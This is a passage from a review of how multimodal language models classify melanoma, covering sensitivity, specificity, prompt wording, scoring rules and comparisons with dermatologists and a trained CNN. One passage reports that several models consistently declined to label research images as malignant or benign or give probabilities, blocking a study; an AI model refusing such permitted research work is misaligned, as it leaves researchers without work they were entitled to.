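The balance between sensitivity and specificity can also change greatly from one version of a model to the next. GPT-4o called most lesions melanoma, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 missed many melanomas, and GPT-5.5 again had higher sensitivity than specificity. Someone who had learned to discount GPT-4o's melanoma answers would be wrong to treat GPT-5 the same way, because the main danger with GPT-5 is being told that a melanoma is benign.

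An extreme operating point also limits how high the Youden index can go. Suppose that half the lesions are melanomas and that the model calls a share f of all the lesions melanoma. Then

f = (sensitivity + false-alarm rate) / 2

Youden index = sensitivity − false-alarm rate

The index cannot exceed 2(1 − f), because sensitivity cannot exceed 1, or 2f, because the false-alarm rate cannot be below 0. For GPT-4o on HAM10000, f was 0.89, so the highest possible index was about 0.22, and its actual index was 0.15. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its limit of 0.15 because all four lesions it flagged were melanomas. GPT-5.4 had the same index but flagged 10 melanomas and 6 nevi. Gemini 3.1 Pro might distinguish the lesions better than its index suggests if it flagged more of them, but four flagged lesions are too few to tell.

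The F1 score, which several of these papers report, is a worse guide. It combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged lesions that are melanoma) and ignores how many benign lesions the model correctly clears:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

On a test set that is half melanoma and half benign, always answering "melanoma" gives a precision of 0.5, a sensitivity of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-5 did not improve on GPT-4o by F1. Both scored about 0.69 on HAM10000, only slightly above that 0.67. GPT-5 did much better by the Youden index, with 0.42 against 0.15 for GPT-4o.

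A model's stated confidence might offer a way to adjust its operating point. Andrei and colleagues turned each answer into a probability of malignancy, so that "benign" with 80% confidence became a 20% chance of cancer. They then calculated the area under the curve (AUC) for each model:

| Model | AUC from yes-or-no answers alone | AUC with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.745 |
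| Gemini 3 | 0.71 | 0.798 |
| Grok 4 | 0.67 | 0.781 |

The increase means that the confidence scores carried some information about which answers were wrong. A user could, for example, treat a low-confidence "benign" as a reason to see a doctor. This would catch some of the missed melanomas but cause more false alarms, and the paper does not give the sensitivity and specificity of such a rule. It would also help little when the model is confident but wrong. Gemini 3's average confidence was 84.6% when it missed a malignant lesion, only slightly below its 86.4% average for correct answers. In the April 2026 test, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average confidence of the three models, 86.9%, but missed most of the melanomas.

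The single answer a user sees is also less stable than the table suggests. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* submitted each image three times, and the models gave at least one conflicting answer in 15.4% to 25.0% of cases. The majority vote hides these conflicts. Claude Opus 4.7 led that test by only three lesions, with 33 correct against 30 for each of the other two models.

### The same model on different images

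GPT-4o's Youden index was 0.15 on HAM10000 and 0.50 on Boostani's dermoscopic images, so the choice of cases may matter as much as the choice of model. Sensitivity was almost identical, at 96.8% and 96.5%, so the entire gap comes from specificity, which was 18.4% on HAM10000 and 53.7% on Boostani's images.

The prompts also differed. Boostani's team asked, "Can you guess the most likely diagnosis? (It is just for research)," and told any model that listed several diagnoses to choose the most likely. GPT-4o could therefore name something other than a nevus or a melanoma. The published percentages imply that, of the 257 nevi in the dermoscopic images, it identified 71 correctly, called 119 melanoma, and gave 67 some other diagnosis. Those 67 diagnoses were wrong, but they counted toward its specificity for melanoma because it had not called those nevi melanoma.

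Sattler's prompt had no third option. If all 67 answers had become "melanoma" under a forced choice, GPT-4o's specificity on Boostani's images would have been 27.6% and its Youden index 0.24. That specificity is close to the 25.3% that Sattler and colleagues found when they gave GPT-4o two options on 998 additional HAM10000 images without melanoma. Counting all 67 as "melanoma" is the worst case for Boostani's result, since GPT-4o might have called many of those lesions benign if forced to choose. Still, the prompt could explain most of the gap even if the cases were equally difficult.

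GPT-4o's specificity also differed between the two Sattler runs, from 18.4% on the first sample to 25.3% on the second. That difference is too large to plausibly be chance if the images were independent. The team discarded incomplete answers in the first run and sorted unclear answers by hand in the second, which may account for some of the difference.

Comparisons that hold the prompt fixed give better evidence that results depend on the cases. In the PH2 study, for example, GPT-4 raised more than three times as many false alarms on atypical nevi as on common ones. In Wang's results, GPT-5's index was 0.28 on the ISIC images and 0.42 on HAM10000, but this is weaker evidence because the ISIC set had only 100 images and chance could produce a gap of that size.

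Changing the model sometimes makes little difference to accuracy on the same images. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the 100 ISIC images that Shifai's team had used to test GPT-4V. GPT-4V had correctly sorted 62 into malignant and benign, and GPT-5 correctly sorted 64. Shifai's team had inferred the label from the model's first diagnosis, whereas Wang's team asked for the label directly. When Wang's team used GPT-5's first diagnosis instead, the model got 61 right. GPT-5 was therefore no better on these images than a model from two years earlier. It did much better than GPT-4o on HAM10000, but there the two teams drew separate samples and defined the comparison group differently.

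On clinical photographs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both had a Youden index of 0.70 in Boostani's study, while the newer models in Andrei's study had indices of 0.30 to 0.42. The newer models are probably not that much worse. The prompt probably contributed to the gap, because Andrei's team demanded one of two labels. Andrei's photographs may also have been harder to classify. The paper gives their source as the "ISIC 2024 Archive," and if that means the images from the 2024 competition, they were small crops from whole-body photographs, with much less detail than a hospital close-up.

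Boostani's photographs may also have contained clues to the patients' ages, which averaged 64.9 years for those with melanoma and 39.5 for those with nevi. A clinical photograph usually includes some of the surrounding skin, so a model could do fairly well by associating wrinkled or sun-damaged skin with melanoma. Nobody has tested whether the models did this.

Boostani's data deposit, *Diagnostic performance of large language models in distinguishing melanoma from nevi* (2025), contains the protocol, the exact prompts and summary tables, but no raw images, so other researchers cannot easily settle these questions with the same pictures. They could, however, test GPT-4o with both Boostani's and Sattler's prompts on the same images from HAM10000, a public collection, which would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

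### Flagging a lesion if either model does

Boostani and colleagues emphasize that at least one of their two models identified melanoma in 96.2% of cases. This figure, which corresponds to 153 of 159 melanomas, must refer to the clinical photographs, because GPT-4o alone caught 96.5% of the melanomas in the dermoscopic images, and also counting those caught by a second model cannot lower that rate. They suggest that, with further training, such models could help prioritize high-risk lesions where specialists are scarce.

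They do not report what happens to the nevi. If a lesion is suspicious whenever either model calls it melanoma, a nevus avoids a false alarm only when both models clear it. The rule's specificity therefore depends on how often the models raise false alarms on the same nevi. It is lowest if they never do:

lowest specificity = specificity of model A + specificity of model B − 1

Flagging a lesion when either model calls it melanoma has the highest specificity if the less specific model also flags every nevus that the more specific model wrongly flags. The rule's specificity then equals that of the less specific model. The next table applies this to the clinical photographs and includes the stricter rule of flagging a lesion only when both models call it melanoma.

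| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 90.6% | 79.4% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 79.6% | 90.6% | 0.70 |
| Either model | 96.2% | 70.0% to 79.4% | 0.66 to 0.76 |
| Both models | About 70% | 90.6% to 100% | 0.61 to 0.70 |

Compared with GPT-4o alone, the either-model rule catches 9 more melanomas and raises up to 26 more false alarms among the 276 nevi. Gemini flagged 9 of the 15 melanomas that GPT-4o missed (60%), but at most 26 of the 219 nevi that GPT-4o had cleared (12%). Random flagging would have produced about the same rate in both groups, so Gemini does add useful information. Whether catching 9 more melanomas justifies up to 26 more false alarms depends on the harm of a missed melanoma and of a false alarm, though many doctors would probably accept that trade. The 96.2% figure alone does not reflect the added false alarms.

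On the dermoscopic images, adding Gemini to GPT-4o makes little difference. GPT-4o missed only 4 of the 115 melanomas, so Gemini could catch at most 4 more, and Gemini itself raised only 3 false alarms. The either-model rule would still have a specificity of only 52% to 54%, almost entirely because of GPT-4o's false alarms.

Flagging a lesion if any model calls it malignant works less well if the models miss the same melanomas. In Andrei's study, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 all missed the same 20 of the 50 malignant lesions, so this rule would catch 60% of the malignant lesions, compared with 52% for Grok 4, the most sensitive of the three. The models wrongly called 9, 3 and 9 of the 50 benign lesions malignant, respectively, but all three made this mistake on only one lesion. The rule would therefore wrongly flag between 10 and 19 benign lesions, for a specificity between 62% and 80%. Its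 Youden index would be at most 0.40, slightly below the 0.42 of Gemini 3 alone.

Later papers have repeated Boostani's result without this qualification. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* calls it notable that the two models together identified melanoma in more than 90% of cases, but does not report their specificity.

### Which current models have no result

As of early December 2026, GPT-5.5 appears to be the newest model with a published sensitivity and specificity for melanoma. There seem to be none for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but on a choice among six diagnoses. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed so much between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 that the older results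 are a poor basis for predicting whether the newest models miss melanomas or raise false alarms.

Part of the delay is ordinary publishing time. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the study of it appeared the following May. Access and cost also contribute. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) left out GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for those reasons and tested cheaper models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

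Some models also refuse to answer. Andrei and colleagues wanted to test a wider range in March 2026, but GPT-5.1, 5.3 and 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Claude models consistently declined to label the images malignant or benign or to give numerical probabilities. The team used GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 instead, which complied. A month later, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did classify lesions for the *AI in Dermato-Oncology* team, which used the companies' own websites and asked for the diagnosis as one of nine items on a form. Andrei's team had used an outside service and a different prompt, and either difference might explain the refusals.

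## How much do the prompt and the scoring rule change the result?

The prompt and the scoring rule can both change the result a lot. Rewording the prompt has mostly reduced one kind of mistake while increasing another, for example, fewer missed melanomas but more false alarms. Adding example images to the prompt has produced larger gains. The scoring rule can have the largest effect. GPT-5 listed three diagnoses for each of 100 ISIC images, and the same lists were 61% correct when only the first diagnosis counted and 92% correct when any of the three did.

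### Two options or an open question

In an extra test for *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT-4 Omni and ChatGPT-4 Turbo*, Sattler's team gave GPT-4o 1,000 images of lesions other than melanoma. When the prompt offered two options, GPT-4o correctly classified 252 of the 998 images that produced a usable answer as not melanoma, or 25.3%. With a non-binary prompt, whose wording the letter does not give, it did so for 59 of 899, or 6.6%. The false-alarm rates were therefore 74.7% and 93.4%. The published table gives 67.1% and 81.6%, probably because of a copying error, since those are the two models' rates in the main test.

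The non-binary prompt left 101 images without a usable answer, but these can't explain the gap, because counting all of them as correct would have raised GPT-4o's score only to 160 out of 1,000. The test can't show whether the two-option prompt made GPT-4o better at recognizing melanoma, because the test images included no melanomas. Any prompt that made the model answer "melanoma" less often would have raised the score, even if it also made the model more likely to miss real melanomas.

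Sattler and colleagues argue that patients at home would get the worse result because they tend to ask open questions, but that may not follow. With Boostani's open question, GPT-4o's specificity was much higher, partly because third diagnoses counted as "not melanoma." "Non-binary" covers many possible prompts, and their scores depend on how researchers score an answer that is neither melanoma nor a plain "no."

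### An exam question or a patient's picture

Chetla, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT-4 in Identifying Diverse Skin Lesions*, tested whether the way a prompt introduces an image affects GPT-4o's accuracy. One prompt presented the image as a question from Step 1, a US medical licensing exam, and the other as "an image from a patient." Both listed the same five diagnoses to choose from, none of them melanoma. The table shows the share of each kind of lesion that GPT-4o identified correctly.

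| Lesion | Exam prompt | Patient prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| Actinic keratosis | 35.6% | 42.3% |
| Benign keratosis | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 47.7% | 24.5% |

With the patient prompt, GPT-4o found about half as many squamous cell carcinomas, another common skin cancer, and somewhat more of the harmless lesions. But the total hardly changed, as these percentages correspond to 350 right answers out of 945 (37%) with the exam prompt and 340 out of 949 (36%) with the patient prompt. The squamous cell result also needs caution, because the team gives HAM10000 as its source and squamous cell carcinoma is not one of that collection's seven classes.

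A second study by the same group, *Evaluating GPT-4o for Automated Classification of Skin Lesions Using the HAM10000 Dataset* (2026), did include melanoma. It used 100 images from each of seven classes and offered all seven as options. One prompt gave the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, and the other left them out. Without these details, GPT-4o identified 95 of the 100 melanomas instead of 83, but it also called 331 of the 600 other lesions melanoma instead of 260. The total number of right answers was again almost the same, at 219 out of 700 instead of 216.

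Moon and Hong (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented VLMs for Multimodal Melanoma Diagnosis*, gave the open-source model LLaVA 8,977 dermoscopic images with patient details. They found a similar trade-off when they varied only the layout of those details.

| Study and model | Patient details in the prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chetla and colleagues, GPT-4o | Included | 83.0% | 56.7% | 0.40 |
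| | Left out | 95.0% | 44.8% | 0.40 |
| Moon and Hong, LLaVA | Short pairs ("Age: 45") | 45.3% | 77.3% | 0.23 |
| | HTML table | 65.4% | 56.8% | 0.22 |
| | Full sentences | 57.3% | 55.8% | 0.13 |

Switching from short pairs to an HTML table raised LLaVA's sensitivity by 20 percentage points and lowered its specificity by about as much. Full sentences made the model worse overall, so wording can also affect how well it separates melanoma from benign lesions, but in both studies the larger effect was on the balance between sensitivity and specificity.

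The order of the answer options can also affect accuracy. McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, tested four small open models on several medical tasks, including 50 melanomas and 50 nevi from the ISIC Archive. Most of the models scored close to chance on the skin images, so the team examined prompt wording in detail on chest X-rays. Putting "no pneumonia" before "pneumonia" raised the accuracy of MedGemma, a Google model adapted for medicine, from 56% to 75%.

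LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, was 50% accurate with every wording, but its answers depended only on the wording. Its F1 scores imply that it never answered "pneumonia" when given two lettered options and gave the abnormal answer for every image when the question took another form.

Melanoma was always option A in Sattler's main test, so a preference for A could have produced GPT-4o's high sensitivity and low specificity. But GPT-4o also called many benign lesions melanoma when melanoma was option E in the 2026 study and when Boostani's team gave it no options, so a preference for the first letter is unlikely to be the main explanation.

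Prompts can also contain hints. Traini, Palmisano and colleagues (2026), in *Framing bias in a large language model*, report that the framing of the prompt influenced how accurately ChatGPT classified melanoma. According to their dataset description (2025), they showed it each image six times, once with a neutral prompt and five times with framed ones.

In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026), Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues compared a prompt that gave no skin type with one that gave a badly wrong type, using 97 malignant lesions. With the wrong type, ChatGPT 5.2 dropped the right diagnosis from its list of three for 10 lesions and added it for 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped it for 6 and added it for 5, which looks like ordinary variation. The ChatGPT result is suggestive, but it rests on 12 changed answers in an exploratory analysis.

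### What happens to refusals

A refusal is neither a right nor a wrong classification, so researchers have to decide how to count it. Sattler's team discarded unclear answers in one test and sorted them by hand in the other. Chetla's team excluded refused images from the 2025 study. Judging by the sample sizes, this removed only five images with the exam prompt and one with the patient prompt, even though the team had chosen the exam wording partly because ChatGPT limits how it answers direct health questions.

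Other studies have used different rules for refusals. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) repeated the question until the model answered. Bhagwat and colleagues planned to score a refusal as zero, but saw none in 5,248 queries.

Whether refusals are left out or counted as errors hardly matters when they are this rare, but it matters a lot when they are common. McLaughlin and colleagues asked Gemma, a small open model from Google, whether chest X-rays showed pneumonia. It was right on 15% of the images, wrong on 1%, and refused to answer for 84%. Its F1 score was 93 out of 100 with refusals left out and 15 with refusals counted as errors. A small change to the prompt can also remove most refusals. Across the four medical tasks, LLaVA refused 72% of the time on average, but never when the team added an instruction to answer in one word.

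Excluding refusals makes a model look better if it refuses the hard cases. Counting refusals as errors treats a patient who gets no answer the same as one whose melanoma the model called benign, although their situations differ. Reporting refusals separately for melanomas and benign lesions would let readers see both effects.

### Example images in the prompt

In few-shot prompting, the researcher puts a few labeled example images in the prompt before the image to classify. The model's parameters stay the same, so this requires no training.

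Wang and Hu (2024), in *Boosting GPT-4V's accuracy in dermoscopic classification with few-shot learning*, tested few-shot learning on the 100 images from Shifai's study. For each image, they drew one to five random examples of melanoma and the same number of nevi from the other 99. They told GPT-4V to find the example most similar to the new image and use that example's label.

| Examples of each class | Accuracy |
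|---|---|
| None | 51.3% |
| One | 71.1% |
| Two to five | 75% to 77% |

Another 100 images from the ISIC Archive gave comparable results. The gain is probably real, but its size depends on the baseline. Shifai's team had found 62% accuracy on the same images without examples, using a different prompt and possibly a different version of the model. From that baseline, the gain is about 14 points instead of 25. The published error bars are narrow because they reflect variation across five repetitions on the same lesions. With only 100 lesions, the usual 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 75% is about 8 points either way.

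Wang and Hu also found that converting the images to grayscale substantially lowered GPT-4V's accuracy, so the model was using color. Choosing the examples most similar to the new image, instead of random ones, did not help. They took equal numbers from each class, so the model saw both melanomas and nevi that resembled the new lesion, which may have made it harder to classify than random examples would.

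Moon and Hong also selected similar examples but got a large improvement. With two retrieved cases in the prompt, LLaVA's sensitivity rose from 45.3% to 65.1% and its specificity from 77.3% to 94.3%. Their method took the two most similar cases whatever their class, so the labels were informative. If both retrieved cases were nevi, the new lesion was probably a nevus too, and LLaVA could have answered correctly by copying the label. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the search program, which could be tested by scoring that program alone, with no language model. Researchers using retrieval also have to make sure the examples don't include another picture of the same lesion, which is easy to overlook in collections like HAM10000.

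More examples seem to help when there are more diagnoses. Shrestha, Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Label-Efficient Cancer Image Classification in Oncology*, tested GPT-4o on 161 HAM10000 images, 23 from each of the seven classes, and shuffled the options. GPT-4o's average F1 score rose from 0.34 without examples to 0.43 with three per class, 0.51 with five and 0.60 with ten. For melanoma alone, it rose from 0.32 to 0.53.

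Even with ten examples per class, though, GPT-4o found only 58% of the melanomas. In Chetla's 2026 study, it found 83% to 95% without any examples, but with so many false alarms that its F1 score for melanoma was below 0.4. The two studies used different prompts and images, so the examples may not be the cause, but a higher F1 score doesn't guarantee fewer missed melanomas.

Average performance can also improve while performance for some patients gets worse. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that adding examples improved performance on darker skin and worsened it on lighter skin.

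### Asking the same question again

Most of these studies ask about each image only once, although a model's answer can depend partly on chance. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* asked three times, and between 8 and 13 of the 52 lesions got conflicting answers, depending on the model.

The team also reports Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

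Of the three models, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest kappa (0.69) and Gemini 3.1 Pro the lowest (0.37). Yet Claude gave conflicting answers on about 12 of the 52 lesions, while another model did so on only 8. The estimate of 12 comes from Claude's kappa. Claude called about half of the lesions malignant, so two of its answers would agree by chance about 50% of the time. When one of three answers differs, only one of the three possible pairs agrees. Conflicts on 12 lesions would therefore give an observed agreement of 1 − (2/3 × 12/52), or 0.85, and a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about 0.69. Gemini called most lesions benign, which makes agreement by chance more likely and lowers kappa for the same number of conflicts.

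Taking a majority vote made little difference to accuracy, even though many individual answers were unstable. Claude went from 62.2% to 63.5%, Gemini from 59.0% to 57.7%, and GPT-5.4 from 58.3% to 57.7%.

The temperature test in *Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images* has the same limitation. It produced nearly identical totals at the two settings, but two runs can match in total while disagreeing on many lesions. The team did not compare prompts as Sattler did, reasoning that GPT-5 is less sensitive to wording, but later listed the lack of prompt testing as a limitation.

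Newer models still give different answers to the same question, at least on a related task. In *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs* (2026), researchers asked each of three models five times for the skin type in each burn photograph. Agreement among a model's repeated answers, measured by kappa, was 0.60 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.86 for Claude Fable 5.

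### Why top-3 accuracy can mislead

Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as right only if the model's first diagnosis is correct, while top-3 accuracy accepts a correct diagnosis anywhere in its first three. When Wang, Amugo and colleagues switched from top-1 to top-3, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 61% to 92% on the ISIC images and from 68% to 96.6% on HAM10000. They concluded that its lists of possible diagnoses offer "far stronger clinical support" than its single best answer.

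Suppose, however, that a model answers "melanoma, nevus, seborrheic keratosis" for every picture. On a test set of 50 melanomas and 50 nevi, its top-1 accuracy is 50%, because melanoma always comes first. Its top-3 accuracy is 100%, because the right diagnosis is always on the list, even though the model doesn't need the image. GPT-5's top-3 accuracy of 92% on the ISIC images is lower than this constant answer would get.

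Having more possible diagnoses makes it harder to pass the test by listing the same three for every image, but only if the diagnoses are reasonably common. With seven equally frequent classes, the same three would include the right diagnosis 3/7 of the time, or 43%. On the full HAM10000 collection, which is mostly nevi, always listing nevus, melanoma and benign keratosis would include the right diagnosis for 89% of the images.

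The paper overstates GPT-5's top-3 sensitivity on the ISIC images and understates its specificity. It reports a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 86.2%, but its accuracy of 92% and F1 score of 91.3% fit only one set of counts, with 42 of the 50 melanomas and all 50 benign lesions correct. Those counts give a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 100%. The reported figures match the share of melanoma answers that were right (42 of 42) and the share of benign answers that were right (50 of 58), so the team probably divided by the wrong totals.

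The paper reports that GPT-5 beat GPT-4V on the first diagnosis, 61% to 36%, but the two scores may also come from different scoring rules. GPT-4V's 36% treats mistaking one benign condition for another as an error. All 12 of GPT-5's errors on benign lesions were malignant diagnoses, so either it never confused two benign conditions or the team didn't count that as a mistake. GPT-4V's score was 62% when such confusions weren't counted as errors.

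### The same lists under three rules

Bhagwat and colleagues show how much the scoring rule can change a comparison between models. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for three ranked diagnoses for each of 656 clinical photographs of many biopsy-confirmed skin diseases. The table shows how both models scored under three rules when the prompt didn't state a skin type.

| What counts as correct | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
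|---|---|---|
| The right diagnosis is first | 23.0% | 31.6% |
| The right diagnosis is anywhere on the list | 45.4% | 53.5% |
| The list includes a cancer if the lesion is malignant, and none if it is benign | 48.9% | 38.1% |

Gemini scores higher than ChatGPT under the first two rules and lower under the third. It listed a cancer among its three guesses for 81.3% of the malignant lesions, compared with 67.3% for ChatGPT. But it also listed one for 77.1% of the benign lesions, compared with 57.5% for ChatGPT, because each additional guess is another chance to raise a false alarm. Under this rule, both models did worse than always answering "benign," which would have been right for 73.9% of the photographs.

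This result also limits what one can infer from the April 2026 forced-choice test, where Gemini 3.1 Pro missed most melanomas but had no false positives. Here it had high sensitivity and very low specificity. The images were different, but the scoring rule probably explains much of the reversal, because a model that ranks a benign diagnosis first can still list melanoma second or third.

Someone also has to decide whether a free-text answer matches the official diagnosis. Bhagwat's team accepted any subtype of melanoma as melanoma, and a dermatologist settled ambiguous cases. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* used a program that matched names to 370 categories by synonyms, exact and approximate spelling, and whether one name contained another. A program is consistent and quick, but checking whether one name contains another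 can produce wrong matches, since "non-melanoma skin cancer" contains the word "melanoma."

### What a list of three is good for

A list of possible diagnoses can still help a doctor decide what to check for, even if the model ranks them incorrectly. If the list includes a plausible diagnosis the doctor had not considered, the doctor can check for it with an examination or biopsy. A list is more useful when there are dozens of possible diseases than when the only question is whether a mole is a melanoma.

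A list of possible diagnoses can still leave out the cancer. GPT-5's three guesses left out melanoma for 8 of the 50 ISIC melanomas and 17 of the 250 in HAM10000. In Bhagwat's study, ChatGPT's list left out the correct cancer for 50.3% of the 171 malignant lesions, and Gemini's did for 32.2%. Some of those lists named a different cancer, which might still have led to a biopsy.

A patient who reads "melanoma, nevus, seborrheic keratosis" doesn't know whether the mole is dangerous. Researchers could make a top-3 score meaningful by also reporting the score from listing the three most common diagnoses for every image, and how often the model lists melanoma for benign lesions.

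## How do these models compare with dermatologists and trained image classifiers?

General-purpose multimodal LLMs have mostly done worse than dermatologists and trained image classifiers. In a 2024 study, GPT-4V recommended biopsies for fewer cancers than any of five dermatologists. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 named fewer lesions correctly than a small image classifier trained on skin images. These two tests used different lesions and neither included all three groups, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking.

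### GPT-4V and five dermatologists

Block and colleagues used 125 lesions from one dermatologist's practice. Biopsy showed that 63 were malignant, including melanoma and other skin cancers, and 62 were benign. They set up three custom versions of ChatGPT, one for dermoscopic images, one for clinical photographs and one for both together, and added a sentence giving the lesion's location on the body. Five board-certified dermatologists judged the same images on slides. The slides were in random order and included extra images, which made it harder to remember a lesion from an earlier round.

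| Images | Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic | GPT-4V | 50.8% | 67.8% | 0.19 |
| | Dermatologists | 75.2% | 69.7% | 0.45 |
| Clinical | GPT-4V | 50.8% | 75.8% | 0.27 |
| | Dermatologists | 83.5% | 57.4% | 0.41 |
| Both | GPT-4V | 66.7% | 79.0% | 0.46 |
| | Dermatologists | 87.0% | 63.2% | 0.50 |

When given both images, GPT-4V scored close to the dermatologists on the Youden index, but it missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. It called 21 of the 63 cancers benign, compared with about 8 for the average dermatologist. The team praised its "remarkable specificity."

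That specificity looks less remarkable given the biopsy recommendations from the round with both images. The table shows how many lesions of each kind each reader would have biopsied.

| Reader | Cancers biopsied (of 63) | Benign lesions biopsied (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist 1 | 53 | 18 |
| Dermatologist 2 | 59 | 37 |
| Dermatologist 3 | 57 | 28 |
| Dermatologist 4 | 56 | 20 |
| Dermatologist 5 | 60 | 44 |
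| GPT-4V | 45 | 20 |

Compared with GPT-4V, Dermatologist 4 would have found 11 more cancers while biopsying the same number of benign lesions, and Dermatologist 1 would have found 8 more while biopsying 2 fewer benign lesions. Averaging the five dermatologists' results hides this because it combines cautious readers, such as Dermatologist 5, with more selective ones. GPT-4V has a higher Youden index for biopsy decisions than Dermatologists 2 and 5, but most patients would probably prefer the extra biopsies, since those two dermatologists would have left only 4 and 3 cancers without a biopsy, compared with 18 for GPT-4V.

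The published table also contains an error that makes GPT-4V look better against the dermatologists than it should. For clinical photographs, it gives both the same negative predictive value (the share of lesions called benign that are benign), 60.3% (47 of 78), but the dermatologists' sensitivity and specificity imply 77.4% (178 of 230). The table also bases the dermatologists' accuracy on 500 readings, although its other rows imply 625. Recalculating from those rows changes each accuracy by no more than about 1 percentage point.

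The significance tests also overstate the certainty of the results, because they treat 315 readings of malignant lesions as independent when they are five people's opinions on the same 63 lesions. This probably doesn't matter for sensitivity, where the gap is large, but the evidence for GPT-4V's higher specificity is weaker than the published P value of .024 suggests.

### GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a ten-year-old network

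GPT-4V is now several generations old. Lynch, a dermatologist, tested newer models on 200 lesions drawn at random from MILK10k, with a fixed number for each of six diagnoses. Histopathology had confirmed every diagnosis. Half were lesions a doctor should not discharge: melanomas, basal cell carcinomas, squamous cell carcinomas and actinic keratoses. The other half were nevi and seborrheic keratoses that had looked worrying enough to biopsy.

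GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 received a clinical photograph and a dermoscopic image of each lesion, with no patient history. Each model had to pick one of the six diagnoses or answer "unsure," state its confidence, and give a second choice. It also had to judge whether the patient could safely go home without treatment, a biopsy or follow-up. Neither model refused a case. The classifier was Inception v3, a convolutional neural network that Google published in 2015. Lynch fine-tuned it (continued its training on a new task) with 68,011 skin images from the ISIC Archive, and the fine-tuning took about twenty minutes on one graphics processor. The network scored both images of a lesion and gave most of the weight to the dermoscopic one.

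The table shows how many lesions of each kind the three models named correctly.

| Diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Nevus | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrheic keratosis | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
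| All | 200 | 84 | 85 | 125 |

The overall gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The CNN's first or second choice was correct for 173 lesions, compared with 134 for GPT-6 Astra and 138 for Claude Fable 5.1.

The evidence is much weaker for melanoma alone. With 30 melanomas, the 95% margin of error on the CNN's 43% is about 18 percentage points either way, so the difference between 13 and 8 could be chance. Most of the CNN's lead came from the 100 harmless lesions, of which it named 63 correctly, against 29 for GPT-6 Astra and 39 for Claude Fable 5.1.

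Each LLM also overused one diagnosis. GPT-6 Astra identified all 25 basal cell carcinomas, but it also gave that diagnosis to 50 other lesions. Claude Fable 5.1 identified 12 of the 20 actinic keratoses and gave that diagnosis to 41 other lesions.

### The wrong cancer or no cancer

Mistaking a melanoma for another skin cancer is usually less harmful than calling it benign. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma will often take a biopsy, and the pathologist can then find the melanoma. The mistake could still do harm, because basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads, so the patient might wait longer for an appointment, and doctors treat some superficial cases with a cream.

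GPT-6 Astra identified 8 of the 30 melanomas correctly and called another 14 basal cell carcinoma, which also calls for treatment, so it called at most 8 benign. The CNN identified more melanomas correctly but called 14 benign (8 nevi and 6 seborrheic keratoses). A doctor who acted only on each model's first diagnosis would therefore have sent home more patients with melanoma by following the CNN than by following GPT-6 Astra.

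GPT-6 Astra's caution led to errors. It wrongly called 50 lesions basal cell carcinoma, and 14 of them were melanomas. At most 23 were squamous cell carcinomas or actinic keratoses, because it misclassified only 23 lesions of those types. The other lesions, at least 13, must have been nevi or seborrheic keratoses.

However, the LLMs did not always err on the side of caution. Both mistook an invasive melanoma on an ear, less than 0.8 millimeters thick, for a seborrheic keratosis and answered that the patient could be discharged. The CNN classified it as a melanoma. Both LLMs mistook a seborrheic keratosis on a leg for an actinic keratosis and advised against discharge, which would have led to an unnecessary appointment but no missed cancer.

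Checking a model's stated confidence would not have caught every error. GPT-6 Astra misclassified another thin melanoma, which had very little pigment, as a basal cell carcinoma with a stated confidence of 95%. Claude Fable 5.1 and the CNN both classified that lesion correctly.

### How fair the test was

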